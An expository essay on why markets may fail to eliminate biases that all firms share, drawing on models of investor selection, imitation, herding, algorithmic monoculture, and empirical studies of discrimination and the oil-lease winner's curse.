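### When all the careful firms make the same bet

A firm that makes good decisions can also fail through bad luck. Blume and Easley report a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms whose profits are random and whose owners decide how much to take out as dividends. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The firms with the best chance of surviving pay out cash more cautiously, and their owners earn less.

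Kuhle's *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) adds a problem that arises only because good decision-makers agree. Each year, firms choose between two technologies, and the market eliminates those whose choice turns out worse. Suppose technology A is the better choice in 90% of years. Careful firms pick A every year, so there is about a 12% chance that they all survive 20 years. Otherwise, they all disappear in the first year that B turns out better. A careless firm that picks A only 80% of the time is less likely to survive any one year (74% instead of 90%), but in a year when B is better, about a fifth of the careless firms will have picked it and survive.

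Kuhle's conclusion that some careless firms always survive holds only if there are very many of them and firms stake everything on one choice each year. With ten careless firms, a few bad years would probably wipe them out too. Still, the example shows a danger of shared advice that is separate from the danger that the advice is wrong. Even if the advice is the best available, firms that all follow it will fail together when it turns out badly.

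### Investors who bet on their beliefs

In product markets, a mistaken firm can get ahead because its mistake lowers the price its rivals receive. Economists have also studied selection among investors, where the reward for accuracy is more direct. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) uses a simple model in which each asset pays £1 if a particular outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Investors divide all their wealth among the assets, and the price of an asset is the average share of wealth that investors put into it, weighted by their wealth. An investor who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible should match the share she puts on each outcome to the probability she gives it, so she should put 70% on an outcome that she thinks has a 70% chance.

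Suppose investors bet on the toss of a fair coin, and all of them believe that heads has a 0.7 chance. A claim that pays £1 on heads then costs 70p, and one that pays £1 on tails costs 30p. An investor with £100 spends £70 on heads and £30 on tails, which buys 100 claims of each kind, so she has £100 after the toss either way. Because no investor gains on any other, a claim that pays 50p on average can sell for 70p forever.

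Another investor now joins, who believes that the chance is 0.6, which is also wrong but closer to the truth than the others' belief. Her £60 on heads buys about 86 claims and her £40 on tails buys about 133. After one head and one tail, her wealth has grown by about 14% relative to everyone else's, and on average this relative wealth doubles about every 10 tosses. If she starts with 1% of all wealth, she will have half of it after roughly 70 tosses.

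The usual measure of how wrong an investor is here is relative entropy, which compares the true chances with the investor's bets:

relative entropy = sum over outcomes of: true chance × log(true chance ÷ share of wealth bet on that outcome)

Relative entropy is zero for an investor who bets the true chances and positive for everyone else. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.087 for a belief of 0.7 and 0.020 for a belief of 0.6. Easley and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio between two investors' wealth grows, on average, by the difference between their relative entropies. Here the difference is 0.067 per toss, which gives the doubling time of about 10 tosses. The price does not appear in this calculation because both investors pay the same one. Spite therefore doesn't work in this market, since an investor can't gain on a rival by moving the price against him.

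As the 0.6 investor takes over, the price of a claim on heads falls from 70p towards 60p, and the last 10p of error remains because nobody is betting against it. Somebody who knew the true chance could still displace her, but more slowly, since their wealth would double relative to hers only about every 34 tosses. Relative entropy rises roughly with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts a better-informed rival's advantage to about a quarter, and small shared errors can last a long time even after somebody has corrected them.

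Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, finds the same pattern in a much richer model, where investors use a public signal to estimate how fast the economy is growing. One type of investor survives, and in the long run interest rates and the reward for bearing risk are what they would be if that type were alone in the market. If all investors are overconfident about the signal, the one with the best guess survives. If some are overconfident and others underconfident, the survivor may be one who dismisses a useful signal as pure noise.

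### Patience and missing markets

Real investors also spend some of their wealth, and they differ in how much risk they like. An early model by Blume and Easley had left the role of accuracy uncertain. According to Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, the model showed that among investors who save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the wealth. But if nobody follows that rule, the investors who prosper most are not necessarily the best forecasters.

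Sandroni studied an economy where people trade assets that produce income and some traders have correct beliefs. He found that, among equally patient traders, only those with correct beliefs survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible outcome. In these economies, traders' survival depends only on their beliefs and patience, not on their taste for risk.

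An investor who is certain that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads considers it impossible that heads will come up only half the time over an endless run of tosses. She will therefore sell all the wealth she would have in that future in exchange for more in the futures she expects. With complete markets, she can find a buyer. If the coin is fair, that future occurs, and the investor who knew the true chance owns the wealth she sold.

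The condition about patience is demanding. Suppose in the coin market the investors who believe 0.7 spend 2% of their wealth each period and the one who believes 0.6 spends 9%. Her extra spending outweighs her better bets, and the more mistaken investors win. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, found a counterexample to one theorem in the 2006 paper. That theorem gave a condition for an investor's share of wealth to shrink to nothing when investors learn and differ in patience. The coin example doesn't depend on the theorem, because one can check it by multiplying out the bets.

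Investors' attitudes to risk can again affect who survives when an economy keeps growing. In Muraviev's model of such an economy, less risk-averse investors tend to survive, whereas the 2006 result applies to economies whose total income stays within fixed bounds.

When markets are incomplete, correct beliefs and equal patience no longer guarantee an investor's survival. Blume and Easley constructed examples in which some investors are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Investors with correct beliefs see that saving now earns a poor return, so they spend more and save less. This is their best choice at those prices, but their wealth shrinks until it is negligible. Sandroni identified an exception. Investors with correct beliefs still have an advantage in incomplete markets if their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they consume.

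Most business decisions are closer to the incomplete case. A baker who has worked out that 105 loaves is the right number can't buy a claim that pays out if the trade handbook is wrong. She can profit from her knowledge only by running a bakery, with the delays and side effects that involves.

### Investors who learn

We might also expect these investors to learn from the results of their bets. Easley and colleagues compare two ways to learn. A Bayesian investor starts with a weighted list of possible chances and, after every toss, shifts weight towards those that predicted it better. A no-regret investor needs no list and instead adjusts her bets so that her regret grows only slowly. Her regret is the gap between the logarithm of her wealth and the logarithm of what she would have had with the best fixed division of her money, chosen in hindsight.

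An investor survives only if her regret stays within a fixed distance of every competitor's. Survival again depends on relative performance, and the standard is strict. A no-regret investor, whose average regret per period shrinks to zero, has learned very well by the usual standards of computer science. She can still lose her entire market share to a Bayesian who counted the true probability among the possibilities from the start.

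But if the true chance is missing from the list, the Bayesian grows more and more certain of the closest wrong answer, and any no-regret investor will eventually displace her. An investor whose best model is off by ε can hold more than half the market for on the order of 1/ε² periods against a competitor whose list includes the true chance. That is 100 periods for an error of 0.1 and 10,000 for an error of 0.01, or about 40 years if a period is a trading day. Slower learners may need longer to displace her.

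Learning doesn't correct a shared bias if everyone considers the same limited list of possibilities. Suppose every investor considers only two possibilities for the coin, 0.6 and 0.8. After enough tosses they will all be nearly certain of 0.6, and the price will settle at 60p. Further tosses will on average make them more confident, but can't lead them to a probability that isn't on their list.

Easley and colleagues propose a safeguard in which the investor follows her Bayesian bets but keeps a running record of what a no-regret learner would have earned on the same tosses. If she falls too far behind, she switches to the no-regret method for good. The record gives her an outside benchmark, a standard of good decisions that does not come from what her competitors do. In the market where everyone has settled on 0.6, she would see from the record that something was wrong even though she had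 lost no money to anyone.

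## Why a profitable correction may go untried or unnoticed

In the four-firm industry, the first firm to stop wasting £5 a unit would raise its profit from £121 to £225. All four managers may still leave that money alone, because none of them sees the £225 in advance. Each manager relies on her own accounts, her rivals' results and whatever advice she takes, and any of these can lead her to miss or reject the correction.

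### Copying what successful firms have in common

Alchian thought that many business conventions arose from copying what successful firms had in common. These included the customary mark-up on costs, "orthodox" accounting ratios and the "proper" advertising policy. Copying makes sense for the manager he describes. She has no clear criterion for her decisions and too much to attend to, conditions keep changing, and she knows that what counts is doing better than her competitors.

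When all firms share a bias, the successful ones share it too. A newcomer who visits the three most profitable bakeries in town will find that they all bake 120 loaves for every 100 they sell, and she may well conclude that this helps them succeed. If she also looked at the bakers who had failed, she would find that they had followed the same rule. She would then know that the rule doesn't distinguish successful bakeries from failed ones, but she still wouldn't know that it wastes money.

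*Competition, Shifting Leadership, and Industry Progress*, by Denrell and Fang, gives a small example of why an observer can't work out which choices are right by comparing firms that all make the same ones. A firm has made three choices, and the observer knows that two of them are right but not which two. A second firm with the same choices and the same result adds no information. But if the second firm also has two right and agrees with the first on only one choice, that choice must be right, because otherwise both firms would have to be right about the two choices on which they disagree.

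In their main model, copying can produce a shared error that was not there at the start. Each of 100 firms has to choose among ten options for each of 100 practices, and only one option per practice is correct. The firms first choose at random, so the average firm gets 10 practices right and the best gets about 18. Almost every correct option is in use somewhere, since the chance that all 100 firms miss a particular one is about 1 in 38,000. In each period, every firm behind the leader has a 5% chance of copying each of the leader's practices. Firms can't tell the leader's good practices from its bad ones, so they copy both. After 500 periods, all the firms perform equally well and the copying has stopped.

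In Denrell and Fang's model, a better leader can leave the whole industry worse off. When one firm started with 30 correct practices, the industry ended up with a lower average than when that firm started with 20. The average recovered only when the leader started with about 50. A firm that starts with 30 stays the sole leader for about ten periods, and every other firm copies it during that time. If only a few firms have a correct practice that the leader lacks, they tend to overwrite it as they copy the leader, and it dies out. No firm can then rediscover it, because the model leaves out experiments.

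Giving the leader a close rival, with 28 correct practices, prevented most of the damage, because the lead changed and firms copied different leaders at different times. The problem also disappeared when firms copied much faster, because the others soon caught up and no firm led alone for long. A trade handbook is like a leader that nobody ever overtakes, so its errors tend to reach everyone who relies on it.

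Copying old firms can also mislead, though it seems safer than copying whoever is ahead this year. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill (1 or 0) and luck. In each period the worst-performing tenth closed and new firms, half of them skilled, took their place. When each firm's luck was fixed at its founding and could occasionally be enormous, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back to about half. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

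This happens because only firms with extreme performance survive 100 rounds. With the kind of luck used in the simulation, a firm that performs at 2 has about a 71% chance of being skilled, but a firm that performs at 20 has only about a 53% chance, because one point of skill hardly matters when luck can be worth 20. If luck followed a bell curve, extreme results would be good evidence of skill. Selection also worked well when firms drew new luck in every period.

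Some luck lasts, such as a bakery's location next to the railway station. Other bakers may copy that bakery even if one in a back street has corrected the handbook's rule.

Alchian saw that a correction can start by accident, when a firm copies others badly and hits on something better, and other firms then copy it. A baker who misreads 120 as 102 could start one this way, provided she repeats the mistake for long enough and somebody works out why she is doing well.

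### Being wrong in company

Copying also protects the manager herself. Alchian observed that it spares her decisions that, "if wrong, become 'inexcusable'", and that people who try something different and fail look reckless.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled this idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). Managers make the same investment decision one after another, and outsiders try to judge from the results which managers are able. Able managers receive informative signals about the investment, and the others receive noise. The crucial assumption is that able managers tend to receive the same signal, whereas noise differs from person to person. A manager who agrees with a colleague therefore looks more able, even when both turn out to be wrong.

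Some made-up numbers show how strong this can be. Half of all managers are able, and nobody, including the managers, knows which half. The able ones all get the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and the rest might as well toss a coin. If outsiders assume that both managers followed their own signals, they will rate the second manager's chance of being able as follows:

| | First manager was right | First manager was wrong |
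|---|---|---|
| Second manager was right | 65% | 53% |
| Second manager was wrong | 13% | 46% |

A manager who decides second does little harm to her reputation if both managers are wrong, but ruins it if she alone is wrong. She also gets less credit for being right alone than for being right along with the first manager, because two able managers would have agreed.

When the second manager's signal contradicts the first manager's decision, the two managers are equally likely to be right. The second manager's reputation will average 33% if she follows her own signal and about 56% if she copies the first manager. If she cared only about her reputation, she would have to be about 88% sure that she was right before she would disagree. Outsiders who understand this will infer less from agreement, but in Scharfstein and Stein's model the second manager still copies the first.

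The result depends on the assumption that able managers tend to receive the same signal. If their signals were independent, outsiders would put the probability that a manager is able at 62% if she was right and 29% if she was wrong, whatever her colleague had done, so copying would not protect anyone's reputation. The assumption seems most plausible where a trade has a standard source of advice. For example, if people think that every competent baker knows the handbook, a baker who ignores it looks ignorant, at least until her results come in.

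This mechanism affects owners less than salaried managers. A bakery owner keeps the whole gain from a correction and can't be fired for trying one, though she may still have to explain half-empty shelves to a bank.

### A shared tool that is better for each firm

Managers may also share a bias because they have all sensibly chosen the best tool available. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. People usually worry that the shared algorithm will fail everywhere at once when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can also do harm in ordinary conditions, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

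In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm chooses to rank applicants with either its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a common algorithm, which gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest applicant on its own list who is still available.

Suppose two bakeries are choosing from three applicants, two good and one bad. A baker who ranks the applicants herself puts the bad one first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. An algorithm puts the bad one first only 5% of the time, second 50% and last 45%. Neither method distinguishes between the two good applicants, so their order is random. If only one bakery were hiring, it would do better to use the algorithm.

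| Bakeries using the algorithm | Risk of a bad hire for a user | Risk of a bad hire for a non-user |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 26% |
| One | 14.5% | 29% |
| Both | 27.5% | – |

Each bakery lowers its own risk by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. If the other relies on its own judgement, switching cuts the risk from 26% to 14.5%, and if the other already uses the algorithm, switching cuts it from 29% to 27.5%. So both switch, and both end up slightly worse off than when neither had it. The algorithm's usual mistake is to put the bad applicant second. When it does this and both bakeries follow its list, the one that hires second hires the bad applicant, whereas a baker with her own list might have caught the mistake.

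Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two general conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list must be better on average than the second name. A firm that hires second then does better with an independent ranking than by taking the next name on its rival's. Second, a firm must be better off hiring after a less accurate rival, because that rival is more likely to leave good applicants behind.

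The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. By the second condition, a firm using its own evaluator does better if its rival also goes back to its own, weaker evaluator. Both firms would therefore gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but both are still worse off than if neither did.

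These errors are random and don't lean in one direction, so the model doesn't directly describe a shared bias, but it does explain how firms could come to share one and keep it. Unlike a wasteful firm, which gains by cutting its own waste, a bakery that drops the algorithm on its own loses. Suppose a tool cuts each firm's unit cost by £8 through better sales forecasts but adds £5 through biased advice on how much to order. A firm that abandons the tool raises its unit cost by £3. To gain, it must keep using the forecasts and reject the ordering advice, which requires knowing which part of the tool's advice is wrong.

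### Four hundred years of accounts

A firm that does drop the bias still has to find out whether this was a good idea. Suppose the correction adds 1 percentage point to its yearly profit margin, while luck makes the margin vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over several years the luck partly averages out. What remains is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years. A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors:

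years needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ yearly gain)²

For a gain of 1 point, this comes to 400 years. Even then, the measured gap has only a 50% chance of passing the test, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 800 years. For a gain of 5 points, it comes to 16 years, and a patient owner might wait that long.

The calculation underestimates how many years the manager needs, because it assumes that she knows exactly what her rivals earn on average and that one year's luck has no bearing on the next. If half of each year's luck carries over into the next, she needs about 1,200 years rather than 400. If the luck is permanent, as with the bakery at the station, no number of years is enough.

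Early results may well be misleading. A firm that gained the full point has a 46% chance of trailing its rivals' average after one year and a 38% chance after ten. Market selection can work even if nobody notices the gain, because the extra profit can pay for growth. But the firm has to stick with the correction, and a manager who has trailed her rivals for three years may have gone back to the handbook.

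Alchian argued that trial and error leads to the best decision only if a manager can classify each trial as a success or a failure, which she can't do when conditions change between trials. Every step must also be an improvement. He compares the manager to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of its own rock but may never reach the top of the mound. A bakery that cuts its spare bread without also changing its baking times might lose customers, even though doing both would have been profitable.

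A firm can avoid much of the noise by measuring directly. The baker can count the loaves she throws away each evening. It is harder to tell how many customers she would lose by baking fewer, but she could test that by alternating between 120 and 105 loaves from week to week. A chain could try 105 in half of its shops. Noise hides a bias much better in decisions that a firm makes rarely and whose costs show up only in total profit, such as whom to promote or when to build a new plant.

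### Combining several sources of advice

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026) partly rebuts *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, which Raghavan co-wrote. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose. They reject the claim that it shuts more people out of jobs, since the number of jobs stays the same, and they find that arguments about people's agency support both sides. They take the loss of information more seriously but offer three replies.

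Separate decision-makers make many of the same errors. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and developers train different algorithms on overlapping data. Firms can therefore share a bias without sharing any tool, which weakens the case for preferring separate judgement to a shared algorithm.

Another reply is that firms can profit by looking for information the common algorithm lacks, so a monoculture can last only if it is accurate enough to keep out new competitors. Hedden and Raghavan support this with a result from *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* by Kleinberg (a different Kleinberg), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026). The result is that when firms choose freely among any number of shared and private sources of advice, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what it would be under the best possible choice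 of sources.

The proof considers the applicants whom the firms would hire under the best choice of sources. If firms that hired earlier have already taken applicants worth at least half of that group's total value, the actual outcome is worth at least half of the best one. Otherwise, more than half of the value was still available at each firm's turn, and firms could have reached it by switching sources. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least that well.

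The second step assumes that advice is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. A tilt violates this assumption, because a tool that always places graduates of one college above better applicants from elsewhere is wrong about those pairs every time. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the loss has no limit if advice can violate the assumption without limit, and they derive weaker guarantees for milder violations. The guarantee is therefore weakest for strongly tilted advice. The claim about upstarts also assumes that some firm suspects the shared tool, is willing to depart from it and can tell that it has gained.

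The third reply is that one shared algorithm can combine all the separate ones. In simulations, Hedden and Raghavan gave each of 1,000 candidates a true value and let firms see noisy estimates of it. Firms that shared one estimate made the worst hires on average, firms with separate estimates did better, and firms that shared the average of all those estimates did best.

Averaging works well here because the errors are independent, but it does not remove a bias that all the sources share. If 105 loaves would be best, and ten advisers give answers that vary independently around 120 with a standard deviation of 10, their average also centres on 120, but with a standard deviation of only about 3. A baker who asks one adviser has about a 7% chance of hearing 105 or less. If she asks for the average of all ten, the chance is about one in a million. Averaging almost eliminates the low answers that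 could have prompted her to correct the bias.

Combining models has a similar limit when developers build them from the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing on the same cases. If the failures come from randomness in training, retraining can help a great deal. But if the data contain no examples of some group, every model may fail on that group. For a group that makes up one person in a thousand, a dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing it, and one of 5,000 people has less than a 1% chance. Developers can solve this problem by collecting more data, but not by training more models on the same data. The benefit of combining real models depends on their error correlation, the degree to which they are wrong on the same cases.

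Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection the most compelling, and it applies to corrections that nobody tries. Suppose people take turns choosing between two options, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If they all share one record, a run of early bad luck may lead everyone to abandon the better option for good. If several groups keep separate records, someone who later looks at all the records will be misled only if every group has abandoned the better option. If four groups each have an independent 20% chance of abandoning it, all four will do so only 0.16% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people identify the better option more often from separate records than from a single shared one.

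Hedden and Raghavan add that large platforms deliberately experiment, and that a few users who ignore the recommendations may be enough to keep an option in use. In hiring, firms also have to try different people, because they can't all employ the same one. But on any given morning, all six bakeries can follow the same rule about how much bread to bake. For choices like this, Hedden and Raghavan accept that their theorem gives a strong reason to prefer separate algorithms.

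They also admit that combining algorithms may be impractical. To capture what hundreds of hiring managers know, a developer would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

### Routines that restrain bias

Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, offer a different defense of markets. They accept that people have biases but argue that surviving firms have routines that limit these biases, whether or not anyone designed the routines for that purpose. Because some practices that look wasteful may limit biases in this way, Manne and Zywicki warn regulators against removing them.

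Their main example comes from the legal scholar Robert Rasmussen's work on banks. Excessive optimism is especially dangerous for a lender, who gets back no more than the agreed repayment if a loan goes well and can lose everything if it goes badly. Many banks check a loan officer's enthusiasm against a credit score. For commercial loans, some large banks have one employee bring in the customer and another, who has never met the customer, decide whether to lend. When a loan gets into trouble, most banks hand it to a separate department, because the person who made it may be too reluctant to give up on it.

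Manne and Zywicki concede that this account has a "just-so" element. Banks might use credit scores simply because the scores are cheap. Still, a firm need not share a bias that everyone in it has. Even if all loan officers are too optimistic, a bank may make sound loans if it separates selling loans from approving them. If that bank prospers and others copy it, lending decisions across the industry can become more sensible than the loan officers' own judgment.

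However, some bank has to adopt the routine before the others do. Manne and Zywicki rely on such differences between firms throughout. They point out that some people are less optimistic than others, so banks that hire the cautious ones should do better. They also treat a firm's survival as some evidence that it is efficient compared with firms that made different decisions and failed. But comparing survivors with failed firms gives no evidence about a decision that both made.

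A routine can also contain the bias. A credit score restrains a loan officer because it comes from outside her office, but it can't correct its own errors. If every bank uses the same score to check its staff, no bank has a check on the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' converging methods of credit assessment "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

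## Evidence from industries: firms against their rivals, and industries against a benchmark

Comparing banks with one another can't show whether a credit score they all use is wrong. Somebody has to check the score against borrowers' repayment records.

Some studies of real industries test whether more biased firms fail sooner than their rivals. Such a comparison can show that market selection works on the differences between firms, but like the market itself, it can't detect an error that all of them make. Detecting a shared error takes an outside benchmark, usually a researcher's own calculation of the most profitable decision. In the town with six bakeries, only someone who had worked out the figure of 105 loaves would find that all six bake too much.

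A benchmark may itself be wrong. If six experienced bakers all disagree with an economist's figure, the economist may have left out something they know, such as how long customers stay away after finding the shelves empty. Comparing rivals avoids this problem, because researchers can count which firms closed without knowing the right decision.

### Employers who discriminate

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) makes the best-known prediction that competition will remove a bias. Becker argued that prejudice against hiring some group of people costs an employer money. Suppose men in some trade earn £20 an hour and equally productive women earn £16. A firm that employs ten women pays £160 an hour for work that costs a firm employing ten men £200, so it can charge lower prices.

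The prediction depends on such a firm existing. Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's version, that "only the least discriminatory firms survive". Arrow added that if any firms did not discriminate at all, only they would survive. If every firm in the trade hires only men, they all pay £200 and none can undercut the others. If the least prejudiced firm hires three women and seven men, it pays £188, and competition can push the others towards three women in ten, but no further until some firm hires a fourth.

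In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2009) tested Becker's prediction on 29,935 Austrian firms founded between 1978 and 2003. In their model, a prejudiced employer overestimates the cost of employing women and underestimates the cost of employing men, so his prejudice is also a bias about costs. Their social security records contained nothing on employers' attitudes, so they measured prejudice by comparing the share of women among a firm's workers about a year after it opened with the industry average at the time. A firm with 20% women in an industry that averaged 46% would count as 26 points below average.

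Firms in the lowest quarter on this measure closed about 18 months sooner than firms in the middle, a large difference given that the typical firm stayed in the records for only about six years. Firms with more women than average did no better than those in the middle. Among firms that survived for five years, those that started with few women increased their share of women the most, perhaps because their owners had learned from poor results. The later journal version, *Competition and gender prejudice* (2014), adds that competition within an industry made prejudiced firms disappear faster.

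The share of women is a rough measure of prejudice, especially in small firms. An owner can easily end up with four men out of five employees by chance, but is unlikely to end up with forty out of fifty that way. The effect was stronger among larger firms, as it should be if the measure picks up prejudice.

A firm with few women may also fail for some other reason, such as a prejudiced manager who is bad at the rest of his job too. To deal with this, Weber and Zulehner used the share of women among everyone hired in the same industry and region, which affects whom a firm can hire regardless of what its owner thinks of women. The estimates also suggested that having few women makes a firm more likely to fail, but in the simpler version of the test they were too imprecise to rule out no effect. If the result is right, a firm with an unprejudiced owner also suffers when few women apply, because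 the harm comes from the cost of employing men.

Because the measure compares each firm with its industry's average, it leaves out any prejudice that the whole industry shares. If women made up 10% of the workforce at every firm in an industry, every firm would count as average. Weber and Zulehner report that Austrian women in full-time work earned about 22% less than men in 2003–2005, or 12% less after allowing for differences in qualifications and type of job, and that the gap had been more or less stable for decades. Prejudice need not explain all of the 12%, but the market seems to have closed the most male-dominated new firms early without much reducing the general level of prejudice. This fits their model, in which new firms keep arriving with the same range of prejudices. They conclude that changing the general level may still require policy.

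Pager measured discrimination more directly. In 2004, she and her colleagues sent teams of three young men to apply in person for jobs at 170 New York businesses. Each team had a black, a white and a Latino applicant, with made-up CVs showing the same education and experience. White applicants got a callback or a job offer 31% of the time, Latino applicants 25% and black applicants 15%.

Pager later found 139 of these employers in a business database and checked which were still in business in 2010, after the financial crisis. Of the 33 that had treated the black applicant worse, 36% had closed, compared with 17% of the other 106. The difference hardly changed when she allowed for the employer's size, sales or industry.

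Twelve of the discriminating employers closed, as did 18 of the others. The difference in closure rates is statistically significant at the usual level, but it would not be if two of the 12 had stayed open. Sending a single team of applicants is also a weak test of whether an employer discriminates, because even a fair employer with one vacancy has to choose somebody. Pager warns that discrimination may not have caused the closures. Managers who choose staff on gut feeling may also invest or borrow on gut feeling, and fail for that reason.

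Pager's audit has an outside benchmark, because it tests whether an employer treats equivalent applicants alike, whatever other employers do. It would have revealed discrimination even if all 139 employers had discriminated. But with no fair employers for comparison, the survival figures could not have shown whether discriminating firms were more likely to fail. Both studies therefore support Becker's prediction only in industries that met his condition, where less prejudiced rivals were available to take the business.

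### Oil companies and the winner's curse

Most bidders for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico may have made the same mistake. The American government auctions the rights tract by tract, by sealed bid. The oil under a tract is worth roughly the same to any company, but nobody knows how much is there, so each company relies on its own experts' estimate.

Even if these estimates are right on average, the winner will usually be a company whose experts were too optimistic. In *Winner's Curse*, Kagel and Levin give that name to the systematic failure to allow for this, which leaves winners with low profits or losses.

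Suppose a tract is worth $100 million, and each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $50 million and $150 million. Every company bids 20% less than its estimate. If only one company bids, it pays $80 million on average and makes $20 million. With three bidders, the highest estimate averages $125 million, so the winner pays $100 million and breaks even. With nine, the highest estimate averages $140 million, so the winner pays $112 million and loses $12 million.

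A company should often bid lower when it faces many rivals, though it may be tempted to bid higher to win. In *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, Kagel advises oil companies to take a little more off their bids once there are more than two or three bidders.

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, first described the problem in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer, Arco had won every tract it bid on at one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the engineers' job was to prevent a repeat. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, quotes their claim that since 1950 the Gulf had "paid off at something less than the local credit union". The credit union was an outside benchmark. A company that compared its returns only with other Gulf bidders' returns would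 have seen nothing unusual.

The engineers also showed how much the companies disagreed. At a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On about a quarter of the tracts, the winner bid at least four times as much as the runner-up. Thaler notes that this fits the winner's curse but doesn't prove that anyone behaved irrationally.

Later estimates of the returns disagree. Thaler reports that Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen (1983) examined 1,223 leases that the government issued in the Gulf between 1954 and 1969. They found that 62% were dry and another 16% lost money. The average lease lost about $192,000 in present value, with later income discounted at 12.5% a year. The bidders' mistake may have been larger than this loss, because the leases benefited from a rise in the price of oil from $3 to $35 a barrel between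 1970 and 1981, which nobody could have foreseen when bidding.

Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau (1987) studied the same sales and reached the opposite conclusion about profits. They discounted by 5% a year after inflation, changed several other assumptions, and found that the companies would have made money even if oil prices had only kept pace with inflation. Whether the industry as a whole did badly therefore depends on assumptions that economists can reasonably dispute.

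Hendricks and his colleagues also tested the bids in a way that depends less on what counts as a normal return. For each of 18 companies or groups of companies, they calculated how much it would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by the same number while its rivals' bids stayed the same. If a company had bid well, its most profitable multiplier would have been one. For 12 of the 18, it was less than one, and the median was 0.68, a cut of about a third. For Texaco it was 0.15. The calculation uses hindsight about which tracts held oil, so some of these companies may only have been unlucky. But if bad luck were the only cause, about as many companies should have earned more by raising their bids as by cutting them. Six of the 18 did not need to cut their bids, so the bias was probably common but not universal.

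Thaler asks what a company should do when it discovers the winner's curse before its rivals do. It can cut its bids, but then it will win very few auctions and soon have little business. In the example with nine bidders, a company that bid 40% below its estimates while the others still bid 20% below theirs would win about one tract in 460, instead of one in nine. It would make about $15 million on that tract, while its rivals lost money on theirs. The company could also bet against its rivals by selling their shares short, but it would have lost money when the price of oil soared.

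Thaler's preferred solution is to tell the rivals, as the three engineers did by publishing, even though a firm that discovers a better method usually keeps it secret. If all nine companies took 40% off, the winner would pay $84 million on average and make $16 million.

It also allows a self-interested explanation of the claim that everybody was overpaying. Oil companies would gain from lower bids even if nobody had been making a mistake, and publishing advice for the whole industry to bid less could help them coordinate without any agreement. Thaler sees something similar in baseball, where team owners seemed to conclude that they were overpaying players whose contracts had ended. He argues that they responded by colluding, and cites the fact that no other team bid for Jack Morris, one of the best pitchers of the 1980s, in the winter of 1986–87.

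Coordination would be hard to keep up in oil auctions, though. If eight companies took 40% off, the ninth could take 35% off, win about twice as many tracts and raise its average profit by about a third. John Morgan, an economist whom AAPG Explorer interviewed, also doubted that bidders could rig lease auctions. And Hendricks and his colleagues calculated that most of the companies would have gained by cutting their bids alone, which should not have been true if they had already been bidding as well as they could on their own. This evidence favours a real mistake, but doesn't rule out that the article also encouraged companies to bid less than they would have in honest competition.

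The companies' shareholders paid for the high bids, while the government gained, because every dollar a company overpaid went to the Treasury. The correction began when Arco's engineers examined their own company's returns and those of the industry, not when the worst bidders went bankrupt. It may also have been incomplete, since AAPG Explorer wrote almost 35 years after the original article that the curse was still common. Kagel and Levin explain that many economists doubted such claims because they thought repeated errors could not last, which is close to the selection argument. The field data were too unreliable to settle the dispute, so researchers turned to laboratory auctions, where they know what the prize is worth.

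### The same price in every store

American retail chains are a less dramatic example, because their shared practice reduces profits without causing losses. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most food, drugstore and general merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though customers' incomes and local competition vary widely between locations.

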